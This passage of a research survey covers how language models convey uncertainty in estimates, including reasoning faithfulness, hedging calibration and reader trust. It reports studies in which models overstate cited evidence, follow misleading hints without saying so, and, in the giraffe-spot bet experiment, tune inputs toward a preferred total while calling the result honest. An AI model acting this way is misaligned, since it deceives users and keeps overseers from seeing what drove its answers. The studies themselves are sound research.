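A model can also report its sources with too much confidence. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) compared the conclusions of research reports with the documents they cite. A grading model judged at least 22% of the conclusions to be materially stronger or broader than the evidence for each of seven systems on each of four sets of questions. For Gemini Deep Research, the share was 85% to 93%. A model would make the same mistake with coffee if its sources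 gave 7 to 14 grams per cup and it wrote "10 grams" without a margin.

Other inputs have no source. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that some claims in assistants' answers matched neither the cited pages nor the other search results, so they probably came from the models' memory. Even a correct citation may not have influenced the answer, because a model can recall a figure first and then find a page that agrees with it. Walters and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which up to 57% of one open model's citations were of this kind.

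### Testing whether the written steps produced the answer

Researchers call a model's written reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. A model might instead reach a number some other way and then write steps that lead to it.

Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by altering that reasoning. For example, if a model has written that a cup takes 10 grams of coffee, a researcher can change this to 20 grams and let the model continue. If the final number halves, the model was using the figure. If the number stays the same, the figure probably had little effect on it. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) uses an older version of the test, which cuts the reasoning off after each sentence and asks for the answer immediately. If the answer stops changing early, the model probably wrote the remaining steps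 to justify a conclusion it had already reached.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) applied a similar test to 16 models, removing individual steps from their reasoning on tasks such as maths problems and judging whether a review is positive. For general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary to reach the answer. For o4-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason, 74% to 88% were necessary on five of the six tasks.

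An unnecessary step isn't always unfaithful, though. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) also found that changing a single step rarely affected the answer, and attributes this to repetition in long reasoning, which lets the model recover the answer from other steps. A derivation with three inputs repeats itself much less, so changing one input should be a more informative test.

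Another method is to plant a hint in the question. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint was that a Stanford professor believed the wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the hinted answer, presumably because of the hint.

The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate was 79.4% when the hint came from a stolen answer key and 35.5% when the hint was that the model had given the same answer before. The exact figures depend on how the transcripts are classified, and a different method raised the overall rate to 82.6%.

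*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might make a model reconsider an option and find real arguments for it.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* by planting nothing in their questions. They asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of reversed questions, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether B came out later than A. Some models consistently gave the same answer, "yes" or "no", to both questions in a pair. This happened with 13.5% of the pairs for GPT-4o-mini, but only 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget.

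In many of these pairs, the model changed the facts between answers. It might give a film a different release date in each answer, with each date supporting the answer it gave. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the reversed wording may simply have led the model to recall a different date. They think this is unlikely to explain everything, partly because some models kept the same facts and switched to a different argument.

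### Giraffe spots and a bet

Models can also adjust the inputs of a Fermi problem to reach a total they prefer. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes as accurately as possible. They also told the models that the user and a friend had a bet under which the two would donate to a good cause if the estimate was above a certain threshold and to a bad one otherwise. In other prompts, they reversed the two causes.

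The threshold was the model's own median answer without the bet, so if the bet had no effect, half of the model's answers should be on the good side. For Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 90% were, and for GPT-5.6, about 58%.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.6's estimate of the total number of giraffe spots had to be below 40 million to help the good cause. It began with 450 spots on each of about 120,000 giraffes, which makes 54 million. It then tried 400 spots (48 million) and called that total "my honest answer regardless of how the question is framed" in its summarised reasoning. But it went on to try 350 (41 million) and settled on 300 (36 million). Qwen models, by contrast, often wrote openly that they were aiming for an estimate that would help the good cause.

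The arithmetic is correct at every step, and a reader can look up the number of giraffes. The adjustment is entirely in the number of spots per giraffe, which is much harder to check. A reader who saw only the final multiplication would have no reason to suspect bias. Betley and colleagues could detect it only by comparing many answers to matching prompts, so even they couldn't tell whether any particular answer was biased.

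Many ordinary questions contain a number that could influence the estimate. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) reports tests of this effect, called anchoring, on seven models. Longer reasoning didn't reduce it. Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced it slightly on all five test questions, but the reduction was not quite statistically significant.

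In the giraffe experiment, most models showed less bias when they reasoned longer. But the models tended to reason longer when their first estimate was on the bad side of the threshold, so the extra reasoning may not be why they were less biased.

### Hidden reasoning, summaries and derivations

Most of these experiments examine a reasoning model's working notes, which users may never see in full. The model writes these notes, often thousands of tokens long, before its answer. With many closed models, users and outside researchers can see only a summary of them. The model then writes the derivation as part of its answer and can leave out much of what the notes contain.

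*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the notes with the answers in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint. Words related to the hint appeared only in the notes in 55.4% of cases, in both the notes and the answer in 32.4%, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in its notes 93% of the time but never in its answers.

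These figures probably overstate the difference. The test counted common words such as "source" and "consistent" as mentions of certain hints, and such words are more likely to appear by chance in long notes than in a short answer.

A summary can also give the wrong impression of the notes. Betley and colleagues compared the two for Claude Opus 4.8 and found that the model almost never admitted in its notes that the bet had influenced its estimate. It seemed more candid in the summaries, because they sometimes left out its claims to be honest or described an influence that it hadn't admitted in the notes. Most of the answers didn't mention any bias.

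When a derivation leaves out the values a model rejected, the reader also learns less about how uncertain the estimate is. In the giraffe example, the model had considered anything from 300 to 450 spots plausible, which gives totals from 36 to 54 million, but a reader who sees only "300 × 120,000" can't tell that the range was this wide.

### Derivations written after the fact

It may not matter whether the model wrote the derivation before or after it arrived at the number. If the inputs are true and the decomposition is sound, the result is a reasonable estimate either way. A reader can also correct an input and recalculate without knowing how the model reasoned.

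This reply works if the decomposition is sound and the reader can look up the inputs. T5's jelly-bean estimate scored 0 because its volumes were wrong, but its decomposition was sound, so anyone who puts in the right volumes gets the reference answer. Correcting the input doesn't fix T5's estimate of the number of people over Europe. Replacing its 10,000 people with the correct 1.27 million gives 12.7 million, about 150 times the reference answer. Yet a grader who looks only at the final numbers would give the Europe estimate 0.98 and the jelly-bean estimate 0.

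Checking also has to be easy enough that people will do it. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents should link every key claim to specific evidence and make sure that verifying it takes little effort. For the coffee estimate, that means naming the table and the season, since a link to a statistics agency's home page would leave the reader to search for the figure.

The steps and sources shown support the number much less when an input is a matter of judgement, like the number of spots on a giraffe. Even with the correct figure for world coffee consumption, a model can reach any total from about 2 to 4 billion cups a day by choosing a value between 14 and 7 grams per cup. If an estimate multiplies three inputs that are each uncertain by a factor of 2 either way, a reader who finds every input plausible would have to accept totals that differ by up to a factor of 64.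 The reader can check this by recalculating with other plausible values, which is easier if the model gives a range for each uncertain input.

Agreement between two derivations in the same answer may be weak evidence that the total is right, because the model may have arrived at the total before writing either one and chosen the inputs of both to match it. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is often more useful for finding reasons to distrust an answer than for certifying that it is correct.

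## What assistants say when nobody asks for a range

Most tests of estimation specify the form of the answer, such as a power of ten or a 90% interval. Someone who asks a chatbot how many cups of coffee the world drinks in a day gives no such instruction, and could get any of the six specimen answers. Researchers have hardly studied how common each kind is.

### The missing count

No published study seems to have counted how often assistants answer estimation questions with a point estimate, a range, a derivation or a source. Studies of chat logs tend to classify what users ask. *WaLLM* (2025), for example, analyses 17,408 interactions with a chatbot on WhatsApp. Of the users who wrote their own questions, 76% asked factual ones in their first session. *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* (2025) sorts WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, into topics such as astronomy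 and statistics.

Even studies that collect estimates can lose this information. In their experiments on giraffe spots, Betley and colleagues told a model to extract the final number from each answer, or to return "UNKNOWN" if the answer ended in a range. Their results would have excluded a reply like specimen B.

A proper count would start with real estimation questions from public logs. Researchers couldn't find these by topic label, since the coffee question could be under food, trade or trivia, so they would need a model to pick out candidates and people to confirm them. The answers in old logs come from old models, so the researchers would put the questions to current assistants, with ordinary settings and no instructions about format. A random sample of about 900 questions per assistant would be enough to estimate a share near 30% to within 3 percentage points.

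Coders would then record separately whether each answer contains:

- a point estimate
- a lower and an upper bound, and a stated level
- hedging words
- a derivation
- a source for at least one input
- a definition of any ambiguous term, such as "cup"
- a question back to the user

At least two people should code some of the same answers, to show whether the categories are clear. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement they would reach by chance:

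κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each mark 20 of 100 answers as hedged, and they agree on 84 of the 100. If each had picked 20 answers at random, they would have agreed on about 68. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.50, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

Hedging is hard to code consistently. In *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026), two raters first coded it with a kappa of 0.498. They then reread the definitions, scored the answers again and agreed on every one. But raters can also agree on a wrong label. Both had marked many requests for clarification as incorrect answers, and the researchers had to change 247 labels.

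Coders also need to see the question. One of the grading models that Betley and colleagues used often refused to classify answers that were only a number, because its instructions didn't say that the answer should be a number of days.

### GPT-5.1's forecast for Montreal

In one published example, Qin and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.1 to forecast the population of Montreal in 2027. It gave a point estimate of about 4.76 million and, without being asked, a "plausible range" of about 4.52 to 4.96 million. The lower bound assumed a decline like the one that ISQ, Quebec's statistical institute, had projected, and the upper bound assumed that the recent trend would continue. GPT-5.1 also specified that the figures were for the metropolitan area and offered to make the same estimate for the city alone.

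This answer has more of the listed features than most of the examples. It has a point estimate, bounds, a definition of "Montreal" and a brief reason for each bound. But it has no stated confidence level, so it gives a range rather than an interval, and "plausible" could mean many things. If 4.52 to 4.96 million is a 90% interval, it implies a 1 in 10 chance that the population falls outside those bounds. If it is a 50% interval and the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the 90% interval would be about 4.2 to 5.3 million.

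The two scenarios don't answer this, because the model gave no probability for either of them or for a more extreme outcome. A reader shouldn't assume 90%. When Qin and Andriushchenko asked models for an interval without naming a confidence level, the intervals contained the outcome only about two times in three.

Qin and Andriushchenko see the Montreal answer as a sign that ranges are a natural way for models to express uncertainty about numbers. The answer shows that GPT-5.1 could give a range without being asked for one, but a single example can't show how often it did. The request was also for a forecast, and forecasts often include a range, so the model might have answered the coffee question differently.

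### Hedging in factual answers

There is much more evidence about hedging words, but most of it comes from questions with short factual answers. Sadi and colleagues registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before scoring any answers. They then gave 142 factual questions to five open-weight models: Google's Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. The prompt asked for accurate and concise answers and didn't mention uncertainty.

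Of the wrong answers, 75.3% contained no hedge, with a range from 60.8% for Gemma 4 to 82.5% for Nemotron. Some of these answers may still have sounded a little cautious, because the raters counted "I think" and "might" as hedges but grouped "likely" and "generally" with plain statements. Only 2.1% of the wrong answers used emphatic words such as "definitely".

The models hedged more often when they were wrong. In a typical set of 100 answers, 17 had a hedge, and 11 of those were wrong. Of the 83 without a hedge, 33 were wrong. A hedge was therefore a reason for extra doubt, but the lack of one was little reason to trust an answer.

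Sadi and colleagues summarise this with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which Podolak and Verma applied to stated confidence. Here AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer is more hedged than a randomly chosen right one, counting a tie as half. A score of 0.5 is again no better than chance.

The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. If we pick one wrong and one right answer at random, there is a 22% chance that only the wrong one is hedged and an 8% chance that only the right one is. The other 70% of pairs are ties. Counting each tie as half gives 0.22 + 0.70/2 = 0.57. The study's own figure is 0.56 because it also includes the emphatic words.

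Each question also had a second version with a crucial detail missing. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo was a chief of became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for the missing information or declined to answer about a third of the time, and guessed the rest of the time. The error rate among attempted answers rose from 39% to 52%, but the models hedged their wrong answers only slightly more often, and that slight increase could be due to chance.

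Only 27 of the 471 attempted answers to these incomplete questions, or 5.7%, stated an assumption or noted that something was missing. This count comes from a text search, which may have missed unusual wordings. If models treat "cup" the same way, most will choose a size without mentioning it, and the user won't know that another reasonable choice could halve the estimate. But a missing name is a much bigger gap than an ambiguous unit, so it is unclear whether the rate would be similar for units.

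The results may not apply to the assistants most people use. The study included no closed models, and it turned reasoning off or used the lowest setting. An instruction to be concise may also discourage caveats. In addition, 14 of the questions referred to multiple-choice options that the models weren't given, which inflated the error rate.

### Do hedges match a model's own uncertainty?

An unhedged wrong answer may accurately reflect a model's confidence. If a model has learned a false fact, it may give the same wrong answer every time, with no sign of doubt. Some researchers therefore compare a model's wording with its consistency. They ask the same question repeatedly and measure how many of the other answers are compatible with the first. For example, "very likely" would be a fair description of a model's confidence if it names the same film director in nine answers out of ten, but "possibly"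 would be better if it names that director only half the time.

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, used this method on three open-weight models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. A score of 1 means the wording matches the model's consistency perfectly, and 0.5 means the two are unrelated, as when every answer sounds certain. The models scored 0.52 or 0.53 with an ordinary prompt, and 0.55 to 0.59 when the prompt asked them to express uncertainty.

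One of their questions was who directed *Two of Us*. With the ordinary prompt, OLMo2 13B answered Bruce Beresford, without hedging. When asked to express uncertainty, it named John Henderson, cited the film database IMDb, and added that it couldn't be absolutely certain. A user who saw only the first answer wouldn't know that the model might name someone else under a different prompt.

Eikema and colleagues then trained the models on their own answers, after adding hedges that matched how consistent each answer was. The better version of this training raised the scores to between 0.71 and 0.79. For OLMo2 13B, training lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points, depending on the questions and the version.

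A model could also use hedges consistently but differently from people. For example, it might write "perhaps" whenever it is 80% confident, and users could learn what it means. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this on 13 models and 11 sets of questions. For each model, they calculated the average consistency of the sentences that contained each hedge and checked whether that average stayed the same on other questions.

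The averages were fairly stable within one set of questions. For GPT-5, the consistency of a new sentence differed from the average for its hedge by 0.11, on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference was 0.26 when the average came from a different set of questions, so a user who had learned what GPT-5's "perhaps" means in one subject couldn't rely on that meaning in another.

Most models seemed to rank their hedges in a similar order across subjects, but largely because of the difference between hedging and not hedging at all. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between rankings was 0.88 when Liu and Cohan counted "no hedge" as an option, and 0.27 when they left it out. So the presence of a hedge gives some information, but the choice between "perhaps" and "probably" often adds little.

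Models also have trouble choosing the right words when they already have the numbers. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, simulated predictions and asked them to pick phrases from a fixed list to describe them. The models usually picked the same phrase when they saw the same prediction again, but their choices didn't reliably follow the order of the numbers. They did worse at this with phrases for how certain a prediction was than with phrases for how likely an event was. Giving them summary statistics didn't fix the problem.

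For estimation questions, a researcher would have to choose how close two answers must be to count as compatible. Two different film directors are clearly incompatible answers, but 2.7 and 2.9 billion cups might be compatible. A model can also be consistently wrong. In the tests by Fortuna and Bertalanič, about 90% of the variance in a typical small model's errors was common to all its answers to a question. Even if a model's hedges matched its consistency perfectly, they wouldn't reflect that part of the error.

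### How the prompt changes hedging

Telling a model to hedge when uncertain can make its wording much more informative. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) tested models on short factual questions from SimpleQA, with and without this instruction. A small model trained on people's ratings of such phrases converted the wording of each answer into a confidence score. The paper then used AUROC to measure how well these scores separated correct answers from incorrect ones.

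| Model | AUROC, plain question | AUROC, told to hedge when uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

The instruction helped Claude Sonnet 4 a great deal but barely helped GPT-5. Part of the improvement may come from models declining to answer, because refusals count as zero confidence in the scores. GPT-5's hedges did become more informative when it reasoned for about 1,000 tokens before answering.

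A prompt can also ask for a percentage instead of words. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested 80 models on multiple-choice questions and had them express their confidence both ways. The words were better calibrated than the percentages and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) also found words better calibrated, in a test that covered seven languages.

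In the first study, words were better than the probabilities a model assigns to its output, but in the second they were worse. This may be because the first study averaged the probabilities of all the tokens in a response, while the second used only the probabilities of the answer options.

Neither result shows that words are better for estimates. "80% confident" has a clear meaning for a multiple-choice answer, which is either right or wrong. But an estimate of 2.9 billion cups is almost certainly not exactly right, so a percentage is only meaningful if the model also gives a range.

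Users can get a model to hedge less as easily as they can get it to hedge more. *Demands Are All You Need* (2026) reports an experiment with 900 answers from GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Half of the 100 questions were factual, such as who wrote *Hamlet*, and half were matters of opinion, such as whether remote work is better than office work. Each question had a version that invited caveats, a plain version, and a version that demanded a straight answer with "no maybes, no qualifiers". A model graded the hedging in each answer from 0 (none) to 4 (avoids commitment).

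| Questions | Caveats invited | Plain question | Straight answer demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | 2.38 | 1.59 | 0.43 |
| Factual | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

The last version explicitly rules out qualifiers, so the models may have been following that instruction rather than responding to the user's tone. A person who checked 100 of the grades gave exactly the same score 67% of the time. That is enough agreement to trust a difference as large as the one between 2.38 and 0.43, but not small differences.

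The factual scores are low partly because most of the questions were very easy. One exception was how many continents there are. When the user invited caveats, all three models scored 3, presumably because the answer depends on how one defines a continent. The ambiguity is similar to that of "cup", and the scores suggest that models can point out such ambiguities when a user invites caveats. The experiment didn't include estimation questions, but a user who demands "just a number" will probably get something like specimen C.

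### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) uses a "chain of command" to resolve conflicts between rules and instructions. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists headings from the February 2025 version, including "Express uncertainty" and "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". Both are guidelines, the lowest level in the chain, so a user's instructions can override them. The rule against lying is one level higher.

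These rules therefore arguably allow a model to drop its caveats when a user demands a straight answer, but they don't allow it to pick a cup size without saying so when nobody has asked it to be brief.

OpenAI has since revised the document. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update on August 18, 2026 added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

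Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* by Askell and Carlsmith, goes into more detail about vagueness. It says Claude should acknowledge uncertainty when it is relevant and avoid conveying beliefs "with more or less confidence than it actually has". It rejects "hedge-everything" help, and calls deliberately vague answers "epistemic cowardice" if the purpose is to avoid controversy or placate people. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always live up to the document.

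The rule about confidence applies in both directions. Suppose a model's beliefs support a 90% interval of 2 to 4 billion cups. Answer F, "between a hundred million and ten billion", would convey too little confidence, and answer E, "2.0 to 2.2 billion", too much. Answer A, "Hard to say, probably billions", would also convey less than the model knows, though probably not out of cowardice, since coffee consumption is unlikely to upset anyone.

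An evaluator could test for this by then asking for a 90% interval. If the model replies with 2 to 4 billion, its first answer left out information it could have given. The test isn't perfect, because the second request may prompt new reasoning.

### Too much hedging or too little?

Complaints that assistants hedge too much mostly concern questions other than estimation. *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models often gave cautious or vague interpretations of social situations. It argues that such answers are less useful to people who want to practise social skills, such as some autistic people. The essay *Is Claude’s genuine uncertainty performative?* quotes Anthropic's own report on Claude Mythos Preview, which has a section on the model's "excessive uncertainty" about its experiences. *Demands Are All You Need* also found far more hedging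 on opinion questions than on factual ones.

The evidence that models hedge too little comes from factual questions they often get wrong, so both complaints can be right. Estimation questions fall between factual questions and matters of opinion, because they have a true answer but nobody knows it exactly. Models might treat them like trivia and state a number flatly, or treat them like matters of opinion and avoid giving one. Only a count of real answers would show which is more common.

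The amount of hedging is also a poor target. If the five models in the study by Sadi and colleagues had hedged every answer, the share of wrong answers without a hedge would have fallen from 75.3% to zero, but the hedges would no longer have helped readers tell right answers from wrong ones (the AUROC would have dropped from 0.56 to 0.5). For the hedges to be more useful, the models would have to move them from right answers to wrong ones, which they can do only with some sign of which answers are doubtful.

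When a model estimates a quantity, it can often replace a hedge with an interval. A reader who sees "perhaps 2.9 billion" can't tell whether 1.5 billion is also plausible. If the model instead writes "about 2.9 billion, with a 90% interval of 2 to 4 billion", the reader can see that 1.5 billion falls outside the likely range.

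## How readers, graders and reward models respond to ranges and hedges

Developers train models partly on ratings from people and from other models, so a model learns to give the kinds of answers that get high ratings. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied how people judge numerical ranges. Research on AI answers is newer and mostly concerns confidence in answers that are either right or wrong.

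### Narrow misses and wide hits

People often prefer a narrow range that misses the truth to a wide one that contains it. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, had people rank estimates in three studies. One question was how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987 (recounted in Yaniv and Foster, 1997, *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*). Participants saw two estimates, "140–150" and "50–300", learned that the answer was 159, and chose the better estimate. About 90% chose "140–150".

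Yaniv and Foster explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. A narrower range is more informative. They measure accuracy by dividing the distance from the range's midpoint to the truth by the range's width. The estimates "120–140" and "130–132" have almost the same midpoint, but the error is about 1.5 times the width of the first and 14 times the width of the second. The second is therefore much worse by this measure because its range is so much narrower.

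The 90% who preferred the narrow range had a reasonable case. The midpoint of the narrow UN range, 145, is slightly closer to the truth than the midpoint of the wide one, 175. If both are 90% intervals, the narrow range also has a better interval score on the log10 scale, 0.54 compared with 0.78 (lower is better). The wide range scores better only if the stated confidence level is above about 93%.

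People might be less forgiving of specimen E, "2.0 to 2.2 billion" cups of coffee, than of "140–150". The error for E is four times the width of its range, compared with 1.4 times for "140–150".

The participants also knew the right answer, which chatbot users usually don't. Yaniv and Foster point out that a listener can see immediately how informative an estimate is, but only learns later how accurate it was. This gives narrow ranges an even bigger advantage than the experiment suggests.

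### What a person's range tells the reader

In their 1997 paper, Yaniv and Foster also asked three groups of about 44 people the same 42 general-knowledge questions.

| Instructions | Ranges that contained the truth |
|---|---|
| Choose a range you feel comfortable with, as if a friend had asked | 55% |
| Give a 95% interval | 43% |
| Give a best guess and a plus-or-minus error | 45% |

The first figure falls to 46% if we exclude answers that covered the whole scale and so could not miss. Asking for 95% intervals did not produce significantly wider ones. Tests of GPT-4o-mini showed that small language models behave in much the same way.

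To reach 95% coverage, the typical person in the second group would have needed intervals 17 times as wide, and the best-calibrated person would have needed intervals 5 times as wide. For example, if an estimate of the US population is 200 to 260 million, making the range 5 times as wide gives 80 to 380 million, and making it 17 times as wide gives a negative lower bound.

Wider ranges still tended to have larger errors. The correlation between width and error size, both on a log scale, averaged between 0.71 and 0.82 in the three groups, and the typical error was roughly as large as the width. Yaniv and Foster therefore suggest reading a person's range as a sign of how big the error may be, without expecting it to contain the truth.

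Psychologists disagree about whether such narrow ranges show overconfidence. A LessWrong post written with Mandelkern argues that people may instead be balancing accuracy against informativeness. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) provide some support for this, finding that people often gave answers more precise than their own confidence justified, especially when they knew little, and that a "don't know" option let them avoid this trade-off. But the second group had explicit instructions to be 95% sure, and whatever their motive, a reader who took their intervals literally would have been misled.

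*Inferring accuracy for judges and items* (1997) found that people who gave narrower ranges captured the true answer less often, although questions that drew narrower ranges had higher hit rates. If the same holds for models, readers can take a narrow range as a good sign when it comes from a model that usually gives wide ones. They would have no reason to trust one model over another because it gave a narrower range for the same question.

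### Trust in ranges and in words

Communicators often worry that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, participants read an official figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK. Some also saw a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

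Trust in the number averaged 4.52 when no uncertainty was stated, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal statement. Only the drop for the verbal statement was statistically significant. Across the four experiments, the range lowered trust by 0.15 standard deviations and the verbal statement by 0.55.

The third experiment compared more formats, using a report that UK unemployment had fallen by 116,000. These are five of them:

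| Wording | Did readers see more uncertainty? | Trust in the number |
|---|---|---|
| "116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)" | yes | no significant change |
| "between 17,000 and 215,000" | yes | lower |
| "116,000 (±99,000)" | yes | lower |
| "an estimated 116,000" | no | no significant change |
| 116,000, with a sentence saying that the figure is uncertain | yes | lower |

The first two rows matter most for estimation questions. Both give the same bounds, but only the range without a point estimate significantly reduced trust. This favours an answer like D, which puts an interval around a number, over one like B, which gives only the bounds. The evidence is limited because only one experiment included a range without a point estimate. The lower trust for "±" also did not recur in the fourth experiment, which used migration figures.

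The word "estimated" had no effect because readers didn't take it as a sign of uncertainty. The same was true of "around" in the fourth experiment, so many readers may not notice the hedge when a model writes "around 2.9 billion".

Halving or doubling the width of the unemployment range did not change how uncertain people thought the number was, but even the widest version stayed within about 10% of the estimate. A range as wide as specimen F's might get a stronger reaction.

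van der Bles and colleagues also tested the formats on 1,531 readers of a live BBC News article. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate of 3.9% made the figure seem more uncertain, with no significant effect on trust.

Other studies found less favourable reactions to ranges. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* cites one in which a range for future COVID-19 deaths lowered trust in scientists. In their 2019 review, van der Bles and colleagues report that 25–49% of participants across several studies saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

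All these numbers came from official or scientific sources, and readers may react differently to numbers from an AI. Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Missing Pieces*, studied this with 51 drivers for services such as Uber and DoorDash. An AI tool recommended working hours and estimated earnings. Some drivers saw only average earnings, while others also saw pessimistic and optimistic figures based on the 10th and 90th percentiles.

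Ranges increased drivers' trust in the tool, although Chen and colleagues had predicted that they would reduce it by making the tool's errors more visible. More cautious wording ("on average, based on historical data") also made drivers more willing to rely on the tool, even when their trust was low. The sample was small for a comparison of four designs, but the drivers had a stake in the estimates and could compare them with what they earned.

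### Hedges and reliance on AI answers

In the largest recent experiment, *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), 5,151 US adults saw a chatbot's answer to a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some answers carried a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label or a percentage (85% or 30%), which the researchers varied independently of whether the answer was right.

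A warning that the chatbot had low confidence barely changed how accurate people thought its answer was. On a five-point scale, answers with high confidence averaged 3.77 and those with low confidence 3.62. People trusted answers less when the confidence was shown as a percentage than when it was shown as a simple label. When people learned which answers were wrong, their trust fell most for answers given with high confidence.

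Interviews with eight users suggest that the effect is weak partly because people interpret confidence percentages differently. Some took the percentage as the probability that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the source. One believed that high confidence meant the AI had checked its work. Readers could misunderstand the "90%" in specimen D in similar ways, so a model might do better to write "I expect the true value to fall in this range nine times out of ten".

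Hedges can greatly reduce how often people accept an AI's wrong answers if they appear on those answers. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, had 210 people judge recorded moves by an AI that was placing puzzle pieces from a person's instructions. With the AI's ordinary messages, people accepted 78% of its wrong moves. When the AI described the piece precisely and the researchers added hedges to moves they knew were wrong, people accepted only 36% of the wrong moves but still accepted 74% of the correct ones.

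In practice, no one knows in advance which moves are wrong. When Poelitz and colleagues placed the hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, people deferred to them without making better decisions. That uncertainty separated right from wrong moves barely better than chance (AUROC of about 0.55). The spontaneous hedges that Sadi and colleagues measured in factual answers were about as weak (0.56). Poelitz and colleagues' experiment involved no numerical ranges, but wider intervals should likewise help readers only if they appear where the errors are larger.

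The amount of detail also affects how persuasive an answer is. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 people judged factual claims and opinions before and after reading an AI's response. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most. The detail consisted of citations, facts and statistics, which a derivation also contains. The study measured how far beliefs moved toward the AI's position, so a derivation with a poor input, like E's, might persuade readers as much as a sound one.

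In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual words or word fragments made people agree with the AI more often, and marking it on the relations within an answer made them click fewer links and do fewer web searches. A model that gives a margin of error for every input to an estimate might therefore discourage readers from checking those inputs, though the study did not test derivations.

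Refusing to answer some questions doesn't seem to make a model's other answers more convincing. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found that people did not see definite answers as more confident when they came from a system that declines when it is unsure. AI advice can also make people less willing to admit their own ignorance. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to advice lowered the rate at which people withheld judgement by about 16 percentage points and their accuracy by about 18 points.

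### What round numbers signal

The rounding of a point estimate can suggest its margin of error. If a friend says a kettle cost $50, people assume it cost about that much, but they take $48 as exact. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reports that speakers use round numbers when they don't know or don't need the exact value. *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days* (Zhang and Schwarz, 2012) found that people also consider estimates in finer units more precise and have more confidence in them.

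On this reading, "3 billion cups", rounded to the nearest billion, is a loose range from 2.5 to 3.5 billion, which includes the reference answer of 2.9 billion. Specimen C, "2.25 billion", covers only 2.245 to 2.255 billion. A model that multiplies rough inputs and copies the result from a calculator ("2,880,000,000 cups") suggests more precision than any of its inputs has.

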